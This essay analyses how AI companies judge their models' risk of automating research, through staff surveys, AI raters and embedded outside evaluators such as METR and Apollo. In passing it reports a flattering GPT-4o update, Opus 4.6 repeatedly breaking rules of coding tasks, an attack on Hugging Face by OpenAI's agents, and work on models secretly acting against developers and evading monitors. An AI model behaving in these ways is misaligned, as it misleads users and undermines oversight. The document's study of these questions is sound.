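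Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gives the same main reason. It also cites an index that combines many benchmark scores, and internal measures of how much AI speeds up the company's research, which Anthropic publishes only in part for competitive reasons. The decision still depends mainly on what employees think of the model, but the section on AI research reports no staff survey. Readers therefore have no count like the one in the card for Mythos Preview, which showed that five of 18 people had given that model at least an even chance of replacing a new recruit.

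### Sixteen answers about Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used the Opus 4.6 survey again in its February 2026 Risk Report, where it argued that the risk of that model or a weaker one causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. METR (2026) reviewed the report's section on automated research. It saw private documents, including the survey questions, under an agreement that gave Anthropic some control over publication. METR wrote two versions of its review and asks readers to rely on the original. The other, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), allows for corrections METR expected Anthropic to make.

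The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software and tools around it. At first, 11 of the 16 employees said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said it was already possible.

Anthropic then contacted the last five to clarify their views. It had some reason to, because several had given other answers that seemed inconsistent, such as doubting that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic reported that all five either had been thinking of an easier or different threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection. The Risk Report concluded, "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined."

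METR found that this was inaccurate. One of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no, and told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". An accurate summary would have been that 15 people thought the chance was below 50% and one had not directly answered.

#### A lowest answer of "under 50%"

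The most cautious answer on the form was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". METR objected that someone who chose it might have thought the chance was anywhere between 0% and 50%. Suppose 15 employees put the chance at 2% and one puts it at 60%. Their average is under 6%. If the 15 put it at 40% instead, the average is about 41%, but in both cases the survey would show 15 people answering "unlikely" and one answering "likely". A company could reasonably treat a 6% chance and a 41% chance very differently, particularly if it wants to call a catastrophe very unlikely.

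#### Following up only some of the answers

METR worried that employees might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than on a form. It had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed these five employees hard, but it saw only summaries of the conversations.

The follow-up could have biased the count even if nobody felt any pressure, because checking only the yes answers can lower the total but not raise it. Suppose four of the 16 employees think the model meets the threshold, but two of them misread the question and answer no. Three of the other 12 also misread it and answer yes, so the first count is five. Interviewing only those five would correct the three mistaken answers and reduce the total to two, while interviewing all 16 would give the correct total of four.

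Anthropic did not follow up the survey on Mythos Preview, but suspected that the numbers would have gone down if it had. If it had again spoken only to those who said yes, the numbers could hardly have gone anywhere but down, because only yes answers could have changed.

#### The survey's heading and size

The survey's title mentioned "ASL 4", the next level of safeguards, and its first lines said it was one of the main inputs for ruling that level in or out. The table with the crucial question had a label about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR thought it was not inappropriate to tell employees the survey's purpose, but that the title and opening might make them somewhat more likely to give answers that ruled ASL 4 out, and that the label might lead them to understate what the model could do. METR did not test either effect.

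Sixteen people are also too few to give much confidence in the result. If 17% of Anthropic's technical staff would have said yes, there is about a 5% chance that 16 people picked at random would all say no. A larger survey would reduce sampling error but not remove a bias that colleagues share.

#### Why METR still accepted the conclusion

METR considered the follow-up, the wording and the sample size minor problems. It was more concerned that the survey lacked finer-grained answers and that people may not be able to answer such questions accurately. It also thought Anthropic had asked too narrow a question. An AI system that wrote all the code, ran the experiments and analysed the results could greatly accelerate research even if people still chose the direction, so the danger could remain even if full automation were ruled out.

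METR would probably have disagreed with the Risk Report's conclusion if it had considered only the report's evidence. It agreed because its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 could not automate research, and because the public had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating research in a dangerous field.

Much of that evidence came from months of public use, so it did not exist when Anthropic decided to release the model. A company will never get the same evidence about a model that it keeps to itself or shares with only a few partners. Staff opinion therefore matters most when outsiders have the least evidence to check it against.

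### Stakes in both directions

Employees could have reasons to give a high answer or a low one. Those who hold shares in the company gain if customers and investors think its models are useful, and employees may also be proud of a model they spent months building. Both are reasons to give a large estimate of the productivity boost, and perhaps to say that the model could replace a researcher. Employees who want to release the model on time have a reason to say that it couldn't, as might those who are reluctant to believe that software could do their job. An employee who worries about AI risks may prefer to say that a model has crossed a threshold so that the company takes more care.

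An employee who wants both to praise the model and to release it could say that it doubled their output but could not replace a colleague. The survey results for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 look much like that. But an honest employee would give the same answer if the model were quick at short tasks and poor at long ones. Staff did report specific weaknesses of this sort, saying that Opus 4.6 had trouble managing ambiguous week-long tasks, changing its plans when it got new information, and keeping track of large bodies of code. The pattern therefore does not show that stakes affected the answers.

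The wish to release Opus 4.6 may also have had less influence than the survey's heading suggests. Anthropic had already promised a sabotage risk report, to the standard the threshold would require, for every model more capable than Opus 4.5. A verdict that Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold would have been embarrassing, but would not necessarily have stopped the release.

Anthropic questioned the answers of the five staff members who first gave higher answers. If the wish to release the model influenced staff, those answers went against their own interest and would normally deserve extra weight. If pride or share ownership was the stronger influence, the answers deserve less weight, and checking them was sensible. An outsider would need to know which influence was stronger to tell whether the follow-up made the survey better or worse.

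METR documented that the form had no answer lower than "under 50%" and that Anthropic followed up with only one side and counted a missing answer as a no. The framing, the follow-up conversations or the employees' stakes could plausibly have changed some answers, but neither METR's review nor the surveys contain evidence that they did.

### How accurately people judge the help they get from AI

Employees with nothing at stake could still be wrong. In early 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers working on open-source projects they knew well, and randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI tools. The programmers predicted that AI would cut the time they needed by 24%. Afterwards they believed it had cut their time by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI.

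The trial had only 16 participants, and their tools are now old. METR repeated it with newer tools in late 2025. AI cut task time by an estimated 18% for programmers who had taken part before and 4% for new recruits, although both results were compatible with no effect. Some programmers declined to take part, or held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI, so the trial probably missed some of the work on which AI helps most. The slowdown in the first trial therefore doesn't show how useful AI is now. Its more lasting result is the gap of about 40 percentage points between how much people thought AI had sped them up and its measured effect. METR knows of no other study that has compared a survey with an experiment on the same people and the same measure.

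These programmers had no verdict to influence, yet on average they overestimated the benefit. Their bias was sincere, so a promise of anonymity would not have removed it.

The same tendency might make the survey about Opus 4.6 more reassuring. People who overestimate how much AI helps them should be too quick to say it could replace a colleague, yet most of the 16 employees said it couldn't. But the employees were also forecasting what the model might do with three months of better tools, and METR was especially sceptical of people's ability to judge the upper limits of a model they had not used for long.

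#### Speed and value

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and company founders. Their median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast. When METR asked in three ways how much more *value* they produced with AI, the medians were between 1.4 and 2 times.

People can gain a lot of speed without producing much more value if they take on work that was not worth doing before. METR gives the example of someone who spends a tenth of the working week building a website with AI that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. If AI makes no difference to the rest of their work, the whole week's work would take 0.9 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9 weeks without it. They could truthfully report that AI had made them 3.9 times as fast, but if the website is barely useful to anyone, they have produced hardly any more value than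 before.

Even the estimates of value may be too high. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold increase on two or more questions. METR could look at the published work of two of them and was confident that both were exaggerating. METR's own staff gave lower estimates than any other group. They may have been more accurate because they knew about the 2025 trial, or they may have relied on it too much. They also had a small stake in the answer, since low estimates agree with METR's best-known result.

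The sample was not representative. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and those with strong views about AI may have been more willing to take part. The survey is better evidence that a question's wording can greatly change the answer than it is of how productive AI makes the average technical worker.

#### Anthropic's larger survey

Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 to learn how AI was changing their work. Respondents reported using Claude in 59% of their work and being 50% more productive because of it. They estimated that the figures had been 28% and 20% a year earlier. They made these earlier estimates from memory, so some of the apparent growth may come from people assuming that they must have improved.

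Anthropic compared these answers with its records. When its engineering teams adopted Claude Code, the number of code changes completed per engineer per day rose by 67%, which roughly agrees with the survey. These records are more objective than opinions, but they count changes without measuring their value. Employees said that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have happened without it, and some of that work was small repairs and convenient tools.

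Anthropic cited METR's first trial as a reason for caution. It also noted that its staff tended not to give Claude the kinds of tasks on which METR's programmers had done badly, so they might really have been gaining more. Staff who choose their tasks well could gain more and still overestimate the benefit.

### What a fourfold gain would mean

The survey for Mythos Preview shows how much can depend on an ambiguous answer. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, complained that Anthropic had not published the question or explained how seriously it took the result. One possible meaning was that AI helped the company as much as if every employee worked four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking. Redwood Research thought this was very unlikely and guessed, with low confidence, that the real figure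 was about 1.55 times.

It also estimated how much faster AI itself would improve. If *L* is the factor by which AI speeds up all of the employees' work, and the company's computing power stays the same, then in Redwood Research's rough model AI progress speeds up by

(2/3) × *L*^0.55 + 1/3.

Two-thirds of progress comes from better methods. Faster employees can find these sooner, but not *L* times sooner, because they still have to wait for computers to run their experiments. The remaining third comes from training models with more computing power, which faster employees do not affect.

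AI progress goes about 1.75 times as fast if *L* is 4, but only about 1.2 times as fast if *L* is 1.55. Doubling the pace, which would meet Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration, requires *L* to be about 5.3. The exponent is uncertain, and Redwood Research considers 0.7 somewhat plausible. With that value, a true fourfold gain would more than double the pace.

Anthropic drew a much more reassuring conclusion from the same survey. Its staff had reported a fourfold productivity gain, and Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace would take a gain about ten times larger, or roughly fortyfold. Redwood Research doubted this estimate unless the survey had mostly recorded a general impression, in which case the fourfold figure would not mean much either.

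Anthropic had better evidence that its staff could be too enthusiastic. In the first weeks of using Mythos Preview, several employees claimed it had made a major research contribution on its own. The company investigated and found that each contribution was real, but smaller than it had seemed or different in kind. In some cases the model had only carried out a person's plan reliably. Anthropic acknowledged that checking only the positive claims introduced some bias, since this would miss any contributions people had overlooked.

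### When testers had doubts and the figures looked good

A company can also make mistakes by distrusting staff opinion. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and agree with them too readily. The company began withdrawing the update within days. It later explained that automated tests had looked good before release, and that the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. But some of its expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off.

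OpenAI chose favourable figures over its testers' vague doubts, and later called this the wrong decision. The testers had noticed something the company wasn't measuring, as none of its tests before release looked specifically for flattery. Users' reactions were a poor check because people often enjoy being flattered.

The testers also had little obvious reason to invent a problem with their employer's product, so their doubts deserved more weight than equally vague praise. But this case became well known because the testers were right. A company that releases a model despite some unease, and then has no trouble, seldom publishes an account of it, so outsiders cannot tell how often such doubts are justified. OpenAI could have treated the doubts as a reason to look further, for example by asking the testers for the conversations that had bothered them and counting how often the model behaved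 the same way.

### Models that rate their developer's progress

A developer can also have a model do the rating. In September 2026, Anthropic published an R&D Automation Index, which estimates what share of its AI research Claude "leads" under human supervision. The estimate rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic noted that its own models made the ratings.

An AI model used as a rater has no shares or career to protect, and it can read far more records than any employee. It can also find faults in its own developer's work. When Anthropic used Claude to compare results across its automated tests, the analysis showed that Opus 4.6 had repeatedly broken the rules of two coding tasks. But the company that trains the rater also has a stake in the ratings, and its training might unintentionally lead the model to overrate work by similar models. A developer that switches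 to a newer model partway through may also mistake a change in the rater for a change in the research.

A developer such as Anthropic could test for these problems by having the old and new raters judge the same records. A random sample could then be rated by a competitor's model and by people who do not know which parts of the work a model did. The direction of the disagreements would matter more than their number, as it did with the assessors in clinical trials.

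### A better survey

METR's simplest recommendation is to add a lower answer option, such as "very unlikely" for a chance below 1%, or to let people write any percentage. It also recommends neutral wording, a larger sample, and reporting how long each person had used the model and with what access. A neutral question might be, "What is the probability, from 0% to 100%, that within three months this model could do all the work of a new entry-level researcher on your team?" The company could publish every answer anonymously, since an average would hide one person's 60% among many low figures.

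METR recommends measuring productivity by asking about value instead of speed. It suggests asking managers or people who study productivity, who might give more grounded answers than the staff who use the tools. Managers can compare several people's work, but they see less of what the model does, and their own reputations may depend on their team's output. Redwood Research would most like to hear from employees who understand exactly what the question means and have thought about AI forecasting, even if they are not typical. A developer could survey all these groups and report each group's answers separately.

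Redwood Research would also prefer an outside organisation to run the surveys and use the same questions at every AI company. Employees might be franker with an outsider than with the team whose report depends on their answers. The outsider could also interview employees chosen at random, whatever they had answered, so that mistakes weren't corrected in only one direction. It could then publish the answers from before and after the interviews so that readers could see any changes.

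With enough respondents, a company could test whether the survey's stated purpose changes the answers. It could tell a randomly chosen half that their answers will help decide whether the model has crossed a threshold, and tell the other half only that the company wants to understand the model. If the first half gives clearly lower answers, the stated purpose has influenced them. Chance would probably hide such an effect in a survey of 16 people, but a large effect might show in a survey of 130.

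Finally, METR would like to survey the same people repeatedly, so that it can compare their forecasts with what they report later. Those later reports would still be opinions, so a developer should also ask about results it can check. For example, before giving the model a project that would take a new researcher a week, the developer could ask each employee for the probability that the model will finish without help. A reviewer who doesn't know the forecasts could then decide whether the model succeeded. After 20 such projects, the developer would know which employees tend to overrate or underrate the model, and could account for that when it next asks them about a threshold.

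## Outside evaluators who depend on the developer's staff

Redwood Research wanted an outside organisation to survey AI companies' staff. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI went further and began admitting embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company with access to its systems, records or staff. The evaluators publish findings for customers, governments and the public, who must decide how far to trust the company but cannot watch it work. These readers are the principal, and the company and its models are the agent.

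OpenAI says it has supported independent tests of unreleased models since GPT-4. A tester can observe directly how a model answers a question, but tests reveal little about how the company trained the model or what has gone wrong when its own staff used it. To learn about those, an evaluator needs employees and internal records.

Suppose a farm's absent owner sends an agronomist to the farm for three weeks. The agronomist has no share in the manager's bonus, and she can count the sheep herself. But she won't know that a field flooded in March unless somebody tells her. If the manager chooses which labourers she meets, he can hide the flood from her without lying.

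When a company chooses which employees an evaluator interviews, its choice can keep the evaluator from learning about a problem. Suppose 100 employees have worked on a model, and ten of them know about a serious problem that the records don't mention. An evaluator who interviews 15 employees chosen at random has an 82% chance of meeting at least one of the ten. If the company chooses 15 senior managers, and none of the ten is a senior manager, the chance is zero. The company may do this unintentionally, by offering the people who are best at explaining the work.

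### Answers that only the evaluator saw

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) shows how much an evaluator can depend on a developer's answers. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe by acting against people's wishes. Anthropic gave METR the full report, including five passages it withheld from the public, and a draft of its internal review. It also answered more than two dozen of METR's questions.

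Some of those answers changed METR's findings. METR had rated it a significant issue that Anthropic gave too little information about whether its training tasks rewarded power-seeking. Anthropic then privately described further automated scans and human checks, and METR downgraded the issue to minor. METR dropped another objection after Anthropic explained why the model had become more willing to help with AI safety research. Readers can't judge these explanations for themselves.

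Anthropic also told METR, unprompted, that one scan had failed on 4% of the training tasks and that an experiment on the model's ability to carry out hidden tasks had methodological problems. The model was probably worse at hiding such tasks than the published score suggested, which was reassuring. But METR became slightly more suspicious that Anthropic's other experiments contained undetected errors.

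METR agreed that the risk was very low, though not negligible. As in its review of Anthropic's argument about automated research, it relied partly on the model's record in public use. It also found that the main evidence for the limits of the model's abilities was the small staff survey it criticised elsewhere.

### How the terms differ

In each arrangement below, the developer chose its evaluator. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, experts have raised this as a threat to the evaluators' independence. Factories in Gujarat also chose their pollution auditors before the reforms there.

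| Arrangement | Access to staff | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, early 2026 | Private answers to METR's questions | Anthropic had some control |
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, July to August | Some technical staff | Broad summary only; OpenAI could redact it |
| METR at Anthropic, announced 15 October | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | No veto; METR can publicly dispute redactions |
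| Apollo Research at OpenAI, announced 16 November | Pre-approved staff, and others once OpenAI knows | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions and must attest to staff statements that Apollo can't prove |

METR's finances are the clearest. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* describes it as a nonprofit that relies on donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations. Companies do give it access to their models and free tokens, the units in which they measure and sell AI use. METR uses both for research and engineering as well as evaluations, so it would lose a useful resource if a company withdrew them. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticises OpenAI's agreements at length, but does not report what OpenAI pays its evaluators, if anything.

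It also doesn't report who can end those agreements early, and neither does CNA for Anthropic's. The power to end an agreement early matters less when the assignment is short. Apollo's team will be at OpenAI for four months, so OpenAI could decline to invite an unwelcome evaluator back. An evaluator that wants to return has a reason to avoid offending the company, even if nobody threatens it.

### The summer pilot at OpenAI

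METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026 to examine how the company monitored its AI agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers could use internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. They worked on OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises, and OpenAI staff accompanied them on site.

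The evaluators found several new weaknesses. OpenAI told them that it had fixed all those affecting the safeguards it was using, and they were careful to attribute this claim to OpenAI. They had not verified it, so the public has only OpenAI's word that the fixes were made.

OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently reveal that it had done so. Readers who don't know about a redaction can't ask what was removed, and they may take the evaluators' silence as evidence that there was nothing more to report. METR and Redwood Research said they expected more transparency in future.

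More access would not have solved every problem. Two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit also investigated the July attack on the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. According to Mother Jones, they had six days on site and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that those agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Evaluators who are short of time must rely more on people who can tell them where to look, usually the developer's employees.

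### METR inside Anthropic

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" too. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving such access to a team from METR. It wanted evaluators to know nearly as much about its systems as it did, without making public any commercial secrets or information that could help malicious people.

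Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague working on the same risks. The evaluators do not get access to customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic fears design secrets could leak because evaluators may also work for its competitors, but it says it will generally try to share design details when an assessment really needs them.

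Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions about its risks, incidents or practices. It can require redactions only in narrow categories agreed beforehand, and METR can say publicly that a redaction goes too far, without revealing the redacted material. METR promised that its report would describe the limits on its work, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. METR had also called for private interviews with staff, so that their managers could not listen.

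These terms are the most generous of Anthropic's three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can publicly challenge. Anthropic may promote an evaluator to a higher tier after a review, which gives evaluators in the lower tiers a reason to please the company.

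Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. One important difference is that the regulator, not the bank, appoints the examiner and decides when the job ends.

### Conclusions without the evidence

Three weeks later, METR published the results of another investigation at Anthropic. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish described this work as separate from the embedded programme. The investigation still gives an early indication of what an evaluator with a lot of access can tell the public.

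METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR called this estimate very uncertain and thought the true figure could be as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR reviewed internal data and held about 15 interviews with staff over 11 weeks.

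In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because staff had put little effort into them and how fast one person works is not the same as how fast the company does. METR relied more on test scores, which also came from Anthropic, but which METR could analyse in several ways to see how much the result changed.

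METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR was free to disclose this and to list important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Redactions mattered much less in METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. There, METR stated that no further redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

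McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing exactly what was driving the speedup would give away commercial secrets and show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. That is a plausible reason for secrecy, but it applies whether METR interpreted the hidden evidence well or badly. METR acknowledged that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust its judgement as well as its honesty.

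There is some reason to trust METR. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. An evaluator anxious to keep its access could easily have left that out. Anthropic's stake in the finding about speed is harder to judge. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors might welcome faster progress, but Amodei had just called for the industry to slow down.

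### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the terms at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. METR will examine OpenAI's largest training run of a certain kind for bad behaviour that the company's own tests may have missed. It can set its own priorities within that run and the access OpenAI agrees to. OpenAI acknowledged that the assessment would be narrower than the one METR had proposed in October. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's tests of whether trained models behave as intended. According to Mother Jones, Transluce has access only to models, documents and researchers OpenAI has approved in advance.

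Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models, will help monitor and debug training. Its work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though the company will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work.

A six-person team at Apollo Research will examine whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers and whether the company would notice. They will test four claims: that training did not reward such behaviour, that strong tests do not provoke it, that models have not tried it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo can test a model itself, but to learn what happened during internal use, it needs OpenAI's monitoring records and reports from employees who noticed something odd.

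#### Contact with pre-approved employees

OpenAI decides which employees Apollo may speak to. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to people not yet on the approved list.

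That helps only if the evaluators know whom to ask for. Suppose an engineer who is not on the list has seen a model behave badly and thinks her team ignored the problem. If she writes to Apollo, OpenAI will learn that she wants to talk before she has told Apollo anything substantial. If she stays silent, Apollo has no reason to ask for her. She may be wrong about the model, but Apollo needs to hear from her to find out.

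On the farm, this would be like letting the agronomist speak freely to the foreman but making her tell the manager whenever a shepherd approached her. That would not bother a shepherd with good news, but one who had found dead sheep might decide not to talk to her.

#### Publishing what employees say

Apollo also cannot publish information based on a conversation with an employee unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report this and explain how the refusal limits the conclusions.

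The attestation rule is useful because an employee may be mistaken or know only part of a story, and attestation makes the company responsible for what the evaluator publishes. If OpenAI attests to something it knows is false, someone may later expose the misreport. The rule also pushes Apollo to look for hard information instead of relying on soft information, as a careful evaluator should.

OpenAI has less reason to attest to bad news than to good news. Suppose employees tell Apollo ten reassuring facts and ten worrying ones, all true. OpenAI attests to every reassuring fact and to four of the worrying ones, and Apollo proves three more from the records. Apollo's reports will then contain all ten reassuring facts but only seven of the worrying ones.

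Apollo can at least tell readers about the three refusals. A refusal should worry them less if OpenAI often refuses for innocent reasons. If OpenAI declines to attest to 60% of claims about serious problems and 10% of harmless claims, the likelihood ratio of a refusal is 6. If it instead declines 50% of harmless claims, perhaps to protect trade secrets, the ratio is 1.2, and a refusal is almost no evidence of a problem. OpenAI could make its refusals more informative by giving a reason for each.

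Apollo is least likely to prove facts about people's decisions. A record may show that a team cancelled a test, but not that it did so because the early results looked bad. Colleagues might have discussed the reason on Slack, but Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the four evaluators can see OpenAI's internal Slack.

### OpenAI's reasons and its critics

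AI companies worry that an evaluator's staff could take secrets to a competitor. Under its agreement with Apollo, OpenAI can withhold information if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property. It can also request redactions of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't request them simply because a finding is unfavourable.

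OpenAI also points out that embedded evaluations have no standards yet. It expects to deepen the relationships over time and share what it learns. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at the company, said that evaluators were getting deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

Confidentiality justifies controlling what evaluators take away and publish more than it justifies controlling whom they meet. In the summer pilot, OpenAI protected its secrets by keeping the evaluators' devices on the premises. An employee can still reveal a secret by accident, though this is less likely if OpenAI chooses and briefs the employee in advance. But OpenAI could brief a much larger group, or let evaluators choose employees at random and object only when it has a specific reason.

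Most critics compared the terms with Altman's promise of "employee-like access". Von Arx said that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees, and that such conversations help evaluators find their blind spots. Mowshowitz was glad that OpenAI had chosen credible evaluators without being forced to. But he thought the company had clearly not kept Altman's promise, and noted that its announcement instead cited the voluntary White House accord of September.

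Mother Jones was harsher, and it disclosed that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright. That stake is a reason to discount its opinion that the assessments don't look independent. Its account of Apollo's terms needs less discounting because Apollo published those terms.

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California was suing OpenAI that autumn, alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". The state's lawyers might be able to use an employee's remark in an evaluator's report, which would give OpenAI more reason to check such remarks first and the public more reason to read them.

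### Three dismissals

In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been its technical contact for the outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. The three later said they worried that OpenAI was retreating from its promise on embedded evaluators. Korbak wrote that the promise had been an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to drop quietly.

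NPR's story does not give OpenAI's reason for dismissing them. The employees' worry about the promise is not evidence that OpenAI fired them for defending it. Korbak may resent his former employer, so his view of its motives deserves a little less weight. But he had worked with evaluators from the inside, and anyone can compare Altman's promise with the published terms.

Whatever their cause, the dismissals could make other employees less candid. If OpenAI dismissed the three for supporting the evaluators, its staff would have good reason to avoid evaluators. If it had an unrelated reason but kept it private, perhaps out of fairness to the people concerned, their colleagues still could not rule out that the three were dismissed for supporting the evaluators. Giving a reason publicly would help only if the staff believed it.

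Silencing even a few employees can make an evaluator much less likely to learn of a serious problem. In the earlier example, ten of 100 employees know about such a problem. If five of the ten would tell an evaluator, 15 interviews with randomly chosen employees have a 56% chance of including at least one of those five. If the dismissals frighten three of them into silence, the chance of interviewing someone who would tell falls to 28%. The evaluator would still hold 15 interviews and might not notice any difference.

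### The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions

Six days after Amodei's and Altman's promises, more than 100 researchers and organisation leaders published an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). It sets out five conditions for credible embedded evaluation. Some signatories, such as the chief executive of Transluce and a member of METR's policy staff, stood to gain from better terms, but the conditions restrict evaluators as well as companies.

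Evaluators should be independent, with full editorial control, no payment that depends on their findings, and no other significant business with the company. METR's reliance on donations fits this well. Goodfire's position is less clear, since its work at OpenAI is mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz cites a news report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. The refusal suggests some independence, though a company that might sell itself has reason to stay on good terms with a possible buyer.

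The forum also wants each company to use several evaluators and let them disclose where they disagree. OpenAI has four, while Anthropic has announced employee-like access only for METR. But OpenAI's evaluators have mostly separate tasks, so they will seldom be able to contradict one another. Two evaluators who independently examined the same training run would be a better check.

The letter allows companies to redact findings only temporarily and only to protect certain interests, such as intellectual property, privacy and public safety. Anthropic's stated reasons for redacting METR's November assessment seem to fall within those interests, yet the redactions removed most of the best evidence. A company can therefore have an acceptable reason for every redaction and still leave the public unable to check the conclusion. The forum's partial remedy is to let evaluators speak to the company's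 board without going through its managers. Directors could then read the redacted findings, though they too may own shares in the company.

Evaluators should have the same access as the company's highly privileged employees, except to sensitive data about customers and other outsiders. They should also be able to talk candidly to relevant staff one to one. Anthropic's agreement with METR comes close, but it also excludes legally privileged material and the design of its models. OpenAI's agreement with Apollo falls well short because OpenAI chooses which staff Apollo talks to.

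The remaining condition is protection from retaliation, including lawsuits and loss of funding, for evaluators whose methods or findings displease the company. The letter does not ask for the same protection for employees who speak to the evaluators. Those employees may lose their careers, whereas an evaluator that loses access can return to its other work.
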